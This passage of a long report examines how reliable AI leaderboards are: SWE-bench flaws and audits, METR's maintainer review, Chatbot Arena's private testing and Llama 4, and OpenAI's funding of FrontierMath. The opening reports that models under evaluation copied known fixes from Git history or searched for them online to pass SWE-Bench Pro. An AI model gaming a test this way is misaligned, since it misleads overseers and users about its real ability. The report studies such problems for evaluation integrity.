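Models may also pass by copying the fix. Programmers use software called Git to record a project's history, and some versions of the benchmark left the later fix in that history, where a model could find it. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that models looked up fixes there or searched for them online. A copied fix passes even the most unreasonable test because it is the patch the test's author had in mind. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub's main addresses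 before its own run of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own leaderboard, had dropped Pro in June because some models copied fixes from the history.

CAIS ran every model in the same plain harness, and this changed which model was ahead. By the developers' own figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4%. CAIS measured 50.5% for GPT-5.4 and 56.7% for Opus. The plain harness may handicap OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.4 rose to 54.7% when CAIS ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, though that is still below Opus's score in the plain harness.

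### What maintainers would accept

The audits mostly concern good patches that fail the tests. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, studied the opposite error, bad patches that pass. It asked four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from AI.

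Maintainers are also inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. On average, acceptance was 35 percentage points below the automated score before this adjustment and about 24 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

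Only some of these rejections show that the tests were wrong. Some patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others worked but were untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Passing those was not a grading error, because SWE-bench was never presented as a test of style. A company that wants usable code will care about both kinds of problem.

METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after review, and that better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers were judging old bugs without their usual automated checks. They may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the 68% and widened the gap. METR found only weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than the test scores, and says its study doesn't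 make benchmarks useless for comparing models.

In the study, METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. It found a valid patch for only one task, or 3.7%, which seems to contradict OpenAI's finding of flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

Most of the difference probably comes from which tasks OpenAI and METR examined. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have unfair tests. METR's failed patches came from a pilot and a later check, and METR didn't choose them for difficulty or at random. On ordinary tasks, some patches fail because they are bad. OpenAI's engineers also looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged individual patches, which can be wrong even when the tests they failed were unfair.

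Twenty-seven tasks is also a very small sample. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The error rate matters because METR's main result counts every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would also refuse. METR got similar results when it corrected for a 3.7% error rate, but the gap would shrink if the tests reject good patches much more often than that.

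### OpenAI as author, user and auditor

OpenAI deserves some credit for the audits. It published evidence against a benchmark released under its own name, and included its own model among those that had memorised answers. Five months later it admitted that its advice about the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, had been wrong. An outsider would have struggled to do the same work, because the Pro audit alone needed opinions from five engineers on each of 286 tasks.

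Still, OpenAI picked the 138 tasks it audited in Verified by its own model's failures, and it decided when to publish each audit. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a post on a Chinese news portal, reports that bloggers accused OpenAI of disowning Pro because Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken GPT-5.5 on it. The post gives little evidence of motive. The audit involved some 1,400 individual reviews, so it had probably begun before Grok's score appeared, and its findings would be just as true if OpenAI had published them sooner because of that score. But a developer that can choose when to retire a test has an advantage, even if it never misuses it.

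A more solid complaint, made in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), is that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task in either audit, although it had released all its labels in 2024. Without them, nobody else can check the judgements or work out a corrected score. A model with 80.9% on Verified could have solved anywhere from 77% to 97% of the 418 tasks that OpenAI didn't find flawed, depending on how many of the flawed ones it passed. With the labels and the model's task-by-task results, anyone could calculate the exact figure.

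### Internal benchmarks and the audit trail

Developers have continued to advertise these scores despite knowing about the flaws. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted beside the model's Pro result that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. In a footnote to its launch of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said its checks had flagged some problems in Verified and Pro for signs of memorisation. These notes are better than no disclosure, but they don't tell customers how much of the score to discount.

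Launch posts have also begun to include benchmarks that only the developer can run, and Ganhotra gives several examples. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for its previous model. It gave no results for competitors and did not describe how it had built or checked the test. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 only with its own earlier model on an internal coding test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, led the announcement of its Composer 2.5 model with results on its own CursorBench.

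An internal test can be good because private tasks are less likely to leak, and OpenAI recommended privately written tests after its audit of Verified. But the audits are also the best argument against trusting an internal test without checking it. Verified was public and three developers had approved every task in it, yet it still contained at least 82 serious flaws. Outsiders cannot check whether Expert-SWE has fewer.

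Ganhotra, whose essay *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication, proposes a rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to disclose:

- how people checked the benchmark, and what they removed
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the tasks don't state
- what the benchmark's owners did to prevent and detect leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
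- a separate score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

The same rule would apply to internal benchmarks. With Verified, it would have let readers see the score with and without the flawed tasks. It would also have discouraged the move to Pro before anyone had checked Pro's tests.

The proposal's public list of hidden requirements would spoil the tasks it describes, because it would show the next model what to write. This hardly matters for Verified, whose original patches have been on GitHub for years, but it would matter for a secret test. The proposal also leaves open who compiles the trail. If a developer audits its own internal benchmark and publishes a summary, customers must still trust the developer, though they can hold it to more specific claims.

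### The tests developers report now

OpenAI's main results no longer include SWE-bench. The coding table in its September 2026 *GPT-6 Astra* lists Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, an index from Artificial Analysis and "Internal Database Migration Tasks". OpenAI reports two Anthropic models' scores on the internal test. Reporting them is an improvement on Expert-SWE, but outsiders still can't run the test.

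The newer public tests address some of the faults in the old ones. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* describes DeepSWE's tasks as written from scratch rather than adapted from old patches, and its tests as written by hand to check what the software does, not how it is coded. If so, no model could have learned the solutions from a project's history. That protection weakens once solutions circulate. DeepSWE may also soon have trouble separating the leading models, since four of the six models in OpenAI's September table scored between 72.7% and 74.1%.

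FrontierCode comes closer to METR's question, because it measures whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real project. The top scores also leave more room for improvement. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports Anthropic's figures for version 2.0: 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI cited the same test when it released GPT-6.2 later in November, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

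Even with a better test, developers still choose how to run it. In its comparison, Anthropic ran Fable at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at a medium one. The setting controls how much computing a model spends on a problem. Fable did worse at its highest setting. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort level. For FrontierCode, it also instructed GPT-6 Astra to avoid unnecessary changes, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says the wording resembles what Codex users get and that it didn't tune the prompt for the test. But the instruction covers exactly what FrontierCode grades, and the note about it is attached only to Astra's scores.

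Cognition, which owns FrontierCode, has commercial ties to companies whose models the benchmark tests. It sells a coding agent called Devin, and OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra quotes Cognition's head of research praising the model and announcing that Devin would use it from the first day.

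## Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

SWE-bench rejects some good answers because it grades with programs that check only for what their programmers expected. Chatbot Arena has no answer key. Visitors to the website put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine a public ranking. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

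In April 2025, Meta drew criticism for taking second place on Chatbot Arena with a version of its Llama 4 model that the public couldn't download. Later that month, a group of researchers accused Arena of letting a few large developers test many versions of their models in private and publish only the best.

### From votes to a score

A visitor types a question and sees two answers side by side, without the models' names. The visitor votes for one or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote the answers. The founders' paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), calls each contest a battle.

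Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sport. It gives each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ*, and the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

If Heron, the model from the railway example, has a strength of 3 and its rival has a strength of 2, Heron should win 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, of their battles. Arena's software looks for the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes, then converts them to a scale like the one for chess ratings, where ten times the strength means 400 more points. On that scale, Heron would be about 70 points ahead of its rival.

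The formula can also compare models that have never faced each other in a battle. If a third model's battles with the rival give it a strength of 1, it should lose to Heron three times out of four. For this to work, the battles must be a fair sample, the questions must stay broadly similar over time, and a chain of battles must connect every model to every other.

Contamination is less of a threat on Chatbot Arena than on a fixed test, because visitors keep asking new questions. The weakness is that visitors also grade the answers. Someone who asks for medical advice may not know which of two confident answers is right, and may choose the friendlier one. The leaderboard therefore measures preference rather than correctness, and LMArena itself described it as showing which models people "genuinely prefer".

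### Second place and 32nd place

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of its models, Maverick, enough for second place. Meta mentioned in the announcement that the score belonged to an experimental chat version, but many readers missed this. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

Arena responded on 8 April with a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental Maverick was customised to please human voters. It released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection and promised to tighten its rules. Arena was partly to blame, because it had ranked a model that outsiders couldn't obtain.

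Meta was also accused of training Llama 4 on the test sets of other benchmarks, a claim that "Benchmarking Is Broken" later repeated. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, said this was "simply not true" and blamed the model's uneven quality on software that still needed adjusting. His denial did not apply to the Arena result, because Meta openly said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation.

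In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This fits what happened on Arena and suggests that Meta also chose versions to suit other tests. But LeCun was leaving on bad terms and had recently said that he had barely been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama. His remark also doesn't support the charge that Meta trained on test sets.

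### The findings of "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Maverick was one of many versions that Meta had tried. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who had made them. From the answers, they identified 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

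Models sometimes misstate their origin, so these counts are approximate. The period also included Meta's major launch, which makes Meta look unusual compared with developers that launched at other times. If researchers can identify a model by questioning it, so can a voter who wants a particular company to win. Singh and colleagues didn't study vote-rigging, but they cite other work showing that it is cheap.

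Eight of the paper's 13 authors work for Cohere, which competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI and has its own models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and explains that Cohere submitted its Aya Expanse model in 2024, noticed that it appeared in surprisingly few battles, and asked Arena why. Cohere's researchers then learned about the private testing. Cohere's commercial interest is a reason to check the paper's numbers, and Arena checked several of them.

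Battles also supply developers with data, because a company that runs its own model sees every question visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from its share of battles. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together, all proprietary models, which developers keep on their own servers, received 61.4%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all battles, while the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3%.

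Testing more private variants also gives a developer more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

The data might help a developer predict future questions. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how many of the training examples came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. An AI model graded each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

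| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became far better at the kind of question people ask on Arena but no better at MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It may have learned the grader's preferences from the Arena examples. But those examples came from real battles on the site, so the model may also have learned to give answers that human visitors would prefer.

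Singh and colleagues also complained that models disappeared without notice. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243, including some of those 47, had almost stopped appearing in battles. They say this hurt open models most, though the difference isn't large. About 88% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models had gone, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

Retiring a model freezes its record while users' prompts keep changing. Russian prompts grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a retired model that was good at Russian would get too little credit. In a simulation with four imaginary models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others. In another, with seven models, having too few battles between some of them mixed up the order of the lower-ranked models. The simulations show how retirement could distort the leaderboard, but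 they don't show that it did.

### What the best of 27 attempts is worth

The paper's most serious charge is that private testing inflates scores. Even if all of Meta's variants had been equally good, some would have scored higher than others by luck, so publishing the highest score would have overstated how good that variant was.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a developer tests *N* variants with the same true skill. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error *s*. The highest score exceeds the truth by less than some amount *x* only if all *N* errors are below *x*. The probability of that is

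P(highest error < *x*) = Φ(*x*/*s*)*ᴺ*

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normal variable falls less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. With 27 variants, this probability reaches one half when Φ(*x*/*s*) is 0.5^(1/27), or about 0.975, which gives *x* = 1.95*s*. The average is slightly higher than this midpoint because the highest error is occasionally very large. It comes to 2.0*s*.

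The gain in points depends on the number of votes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The expected maximum of 50 errors is 2.25*s*, where *s* is the standard error, so Arena's figure implies an *s* of about 5 points. That is plausible, because the textbook standard error for a model that wins half its battles is about 6 points after 3,000 votes, and ties lower it slightly. Cohere's test models had wider margins of error, which imply an *s* of about 11 points.

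| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score | If *s* is 5 points | If *s* is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00*s* | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25*s* | 11 | 25 |

Luck alone would therefore have given the best of 27 equal variants an extra 10 to 22 points. It would appear to win 51% to 53% of battles against an equal opponent, instead of 50%. That's a small error in estimated skill, but it can change a model's rank because many models have similar scores.

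Singh and colleagues give much larger figures. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since 20 attempts should help more than 10. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread behind these numbers arbitrarily. The objection has merit, because gaining 50 points from 20 equal variants would require an *s* of about 27, several times the error after 3,000 votes.

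But real variants aren't equally good. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and *s* is 5, the highest-scoring of 27 would score about 41 points above the average variant, and only 2 or 3 of those points would be luck. LMArena says that any substantial gain must come from real improvement and that helping developers find their best model is good. With the numbers above, most of the gain would be real, in the sense that new voters would also prefer the chosen variant.

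New votes can correct for luck in a model's score, but not for tuning to voters' taste. If a developer tries 27 personalities and keeps the one that visitors like best, the next thousand visitors will probably like it too. The score would then accurately measure popularity on Arena but might still be a poor guide to the model's reasoning or reliability. If the developer releases a different model, as Meta did, its users don't even get the personality that Arena visitors preferred.

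### Arena's other replies

LMArena also disputed the paper's figures for open models. It said the paper put them at 8.8% of the leaderboard, compared with 40.9% in official statistics, because the calculation left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute is mostly about which models to call open. Proprietary models are the majority by either count. Cohere's *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a web summary of the paper, mistakenly says proprietary developers got 62.8% of the data. In the paper, that is the combined share of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, whose Llama models are open-weight.

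The two sides also drew different conclusions from an experiment in which Cohere submitted the same model twice under different names, without telling Arena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, since the gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error, but it doesn't rebut the paper, because a developer can benefit from noise by publishing the better of two scores. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of just over two standard errors, which probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

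LMArena had the better argument about the training experiment. The "relative performance gains of up to 112%" in the paper's abstract refer to a rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had defended using it by citing a 98.6% correlation between its rankings and Arena's. That correlation describes existing models and may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. If human voters had reacted in the same way as the AI grader, the gain would have been around 200 Arena points, but nobody tested this.

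Whether Arena gave large developers special treatment is harder to settle. LMArena said that any developer could submit as many private variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies simply make more models. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two or three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But some of Cohere's tests were part of the experiment, so they show that a company could get access once it knew to ask, not that every company knew.

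LMArena also rejected the claim that private testing was an "unstated policy", because it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants. Evidently this wasn't clear from the published rules, and the best-of-27 problem depends on developers being able to do it.

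The remaining disagreement was over how often each model appears. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. Appearing more often makes a model's score more precise without raising its expected value. It also gives the developer more data, which LMArena's explanation doesn't address.

Uneven numbers of battles may also distort the rankings. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a University of Michigan study that compared ranking methods. The study found that Bradley–Terry was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, and that a new model could otherwise look too strong. Glicko, a method used in e-sports, handled uneven numbers better. Arena now reweights the votes when it calculates scores, which should correct for models meeting an unrepresentative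 set of opponents but can't make up for a model having few votes.

### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, adopts one fully and parts of others.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted for private variants. Arena gives their results to the developer and removes them from the site. Developers can't stop the test of a public model once it begins. |
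| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Developers may test several, as far as Arena's system allows. |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena may retire a model when a newer version exists or when several developers offer cheaper and better ones. |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Partly adopted. Public models normally have equal chances of appearing, but Arena may show new or leading ones more often. |
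| List every retired model | Adopted. |

The policy would probably have prevented Meta from taking second place. It allows only publicly available models on the leaderboard, except those about to be released. A developer that uses the exception must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score until it has retested the model.

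Arena now accounts for luck better than it did, but less precisely than it first promised. In 2025 LMArena said it would mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Under the new policy, Arena marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model has "enough" new votes, but doesn't specify how many. The number matters if Arena combines the old votes with the new ones, because a score that was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points too high after another 2,000.

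Arena also shows the best and worst rank each model could have given the margins of error, which should discourage people from reading much into a three-point lead. But the margins are calculated as if each score were the developer's only attempt, so they don't account for a developer having picked it from many. A reader who knew the number of variants and votes could make a rough correction using the table above. Singh and colleagues asked for developers to disclose the number of variants, but the 2026 policy doesn't require it.

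Arena still allows developers to tune their models. It gives them the conversations from their private tests to help them improve the models, and lets them choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a visitor's question. Each battle must include at least one public model, and up to 80% of battles can also include an unreleased one.

### Who pays Arena

Arena began as a university project and became a company in April 2025, the month of both controversies. That September it introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives developers and other businesses detailed reports on how Arena's visitors judge their models. The Next Web reports that the service was earning at an annual rate of $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. These figures are recent sales projected over a year, and the income isn't guaranteed because customers pay for what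 they use.

Several of the largest developers on the leaderboard are Arena's customers. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. TechCrunch adds Anthropic in the description of a March 2026 podcast in which the founders are asked whether money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic creates a conflict of interest. Sacra, an investment research firm, infers from the speed of Arena's growth that its early revenue came mainly from a few leading developers and large companies.

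Investors also put $150 million into Arena in the January 2026 funding round, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports a further round in October that valued the company at $3.1 billion. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, describes it as a "free and independent platform" and reports more than 82 million votes. When LMArena announced the paid service in *New Product*, it promised to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest".

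There's no evidence that a payment has ever changed a model's rank. Arena's customers include several rival developers, so favouring one would be a large risk. Arena publishes a portion of the votes and the code that calculates the rankings, which lets outsiders check some of its work. However, Singh and colleagues found that the published data left out battles from the private tests, so outsiders can't check those in the same way.

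The money gives Arena a more direct interest in its rules for private testing. According to Sacra, Arena charges customers based on the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, and lets them test models before release. A strict limit on private variants would make the public ranking easier to trust, but could reduce how much testing Arena sells.

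## FrontierMath and Scale AI's leaderboards

Like Arena, some other evaluators sell services to the companies they rank. OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, to write a hard mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath, then advertised its o3 model with a FrontierMath score. Scale AI sells training data to developers and ranks models on its own leaderboards.

Ties like these can raise a developer's score without anyone faking a result. The developer may see the test questions in advance or buy training data from the people who write or grade the test. The evaluator may choose topics that suit a paying customer.

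### What OpenAI bought

FrontierMath consists of original problems written by mathematicians, each with an answer that a program can check. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the original deal. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could read all the questions and all the solutions except those for a planned group of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch's list of paid work gives no price. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2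 million to make.

Epoch later added Tier 4, also with OpenAI's money. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact terms of access at that model's release:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Questions OpenAI had | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI had | 237 | 28 |
| Solutions Epoch withheld | 53 | 20 |

The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would own and see even the questions whose solutions Epoch withheld. OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve those 53 questions, a small expense for a company its size, though there's no sign that it has. Tier 4 is better protected because Epoch gave OpenAI neither the questions nor the solutions for 20 problems. But even these questions reach OpenAI's servers when Epoch tests an OpenAI model. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website,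 according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

### What the mathematicians knew

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, the day OpenAI unveiled o3, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch still didn't disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

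More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to FrontierMath. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, many of them knew nothing about the funding even after the o3 announcement. Epoch had made contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems or type them into online editors. Most of them probably assumed that only Epoch would hold the problems and run the test.

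Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have "negotiated harder" for the right to tell contributors.

Epoch then published the contract's terms, which show that it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement to the public but was always free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. It told only some of them, and its accounts differ on whether it named OpenAI. Besiroglu wrote that it hadn't, whereas Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) says that contributors who asked did learn about OpenAI.

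### o3's 25% and 10%

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, up from the previous best model's 2.0%, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In April 2025, after o3's release, Epoch tested it and got about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

The best-documented reason for the gap is computing power. When OpenAI announced the result, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning o3 could use an unusual amount of computing on each problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out, but the chart gave that score much less prominence.

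The model had changed as well. OpenAI said it had tuned the released o3 for speed, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early o3 on its own puzzles, also found that the public model was different.

The two tests also used different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI ran o3 on 180 problems and Epoch on 290. This can't explain the whole gap. Ten per cent of 290 is 29 problems, and even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, the released model would have solved only 16% of that set. (The sum assumes that Epoch kept nearly all the older problems.)

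Epoch suggests that OpenAI may also have used a better harness, but Epoch is guessing because it took no part in OpenAI's tests. A similar gap for a smaller model makes the guess more plausible. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that for o3-mini with high reasoning effort, OpenAI claimed over 32% and Epoch got 11%. Both figures are for a model OpenAI was releasing, so a later change to the model is a less likely cause of the gap.

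On Epoch's test, the o3 model that people used in April scored less than half of what OpenAI had advertised, but none of this is evidence that o3 had learned the answers.

### Whether the access helped

According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, said publicly that the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the 25% score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. No published evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. A written promise might not have reassured everyone either, since one LessWrong contributor asked how anybody would check it.

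OpenAI could also have gained without training on the problems. A developer with its own copy of a test can run it on dozens of experimental models and keep whichever design changes raise the score. Commenters on LessWrong thought this was more valuable than the problems themselves, and *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* discusses how access can help without training. Rivals had no copy, so they had to wait for Epoch to test their models. McAleese's statement, if accurate, rules out this use of the test for o1 and o3, but it doesn't cover later models.

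The withheld solutions allow a partial check. A model that had learned the solutions should do much better on problems where OpenAI had them. Epoch has published the comparison for several OpenAI models, including GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4*:

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solution | Solved where Epoch withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (either of two runs) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
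| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that Epoch had kept from OpenAI. Epoch described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting". But the withheld problems may be easier, which could hide a small benefit from access. Scores for Google's or Anthropic's models on the same two groups of problems would help show whether they are, since neither company had any of the solutions.

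On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the rest. Only 53 problems are in the second group, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points lower to 25 points higher. Wholesale memorisation is very unlikely, because a model that had memorised 237 solutions would have solved far more than half of those problems, but a modest advantage is still possible. These models also came after o3, so their scores can't show what OpenAI did with the problems in 2024.

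Faulty problems also weaken the scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, or 42% in all. Wrong answers in the key could help detect memorisation, because a model that repeats an odd mistake from the key has probably seen it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark in June 2026, so a developer could come first without OpenAI's access.

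### Epoch's terms since 2025

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted in June 2025 that this had "diminished confidence" in the results of OpenAI's models. Sevilla promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them. Epoch would also tell every contributor where the money came from, and name the funders when it released a benchmark.

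A newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, follows these rules. Epoch launched it in July 2026 and is its sole owner. It consists of problems that nobody has solved, each with a program that checks a proposed solution. Any company can buy the checking programs, though OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. There are no known answers to leak, but a buyer can check unlimited attempts without waiting for Epoch. That matters less than on an ordinary test, because a model that succeeds on its thousandth attempt has still solved an open problem.

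Epoch still takes money from developers whose models it tests. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI. The list may omit jobs worth less than $30,000. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. But most of its income comes from grants and donations, including $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so losing one developer's business probably wouldn't threaten Epoch.

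At least one paying developer got a poor result. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 in 2025, and Epoch published a score of 2% on Tier 4. Technical errors spoiled 8 of the 48 questions, so the score might otherwise have been slightly higher. Epoch had signed no confidentiality agreement and says it would have published any result. An independent evaluator, as defined earlier, needs no permission to publish and has nothing to gain. Epoch meets the first condition but does less well on the second.

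### Scale AI as supplier and judge

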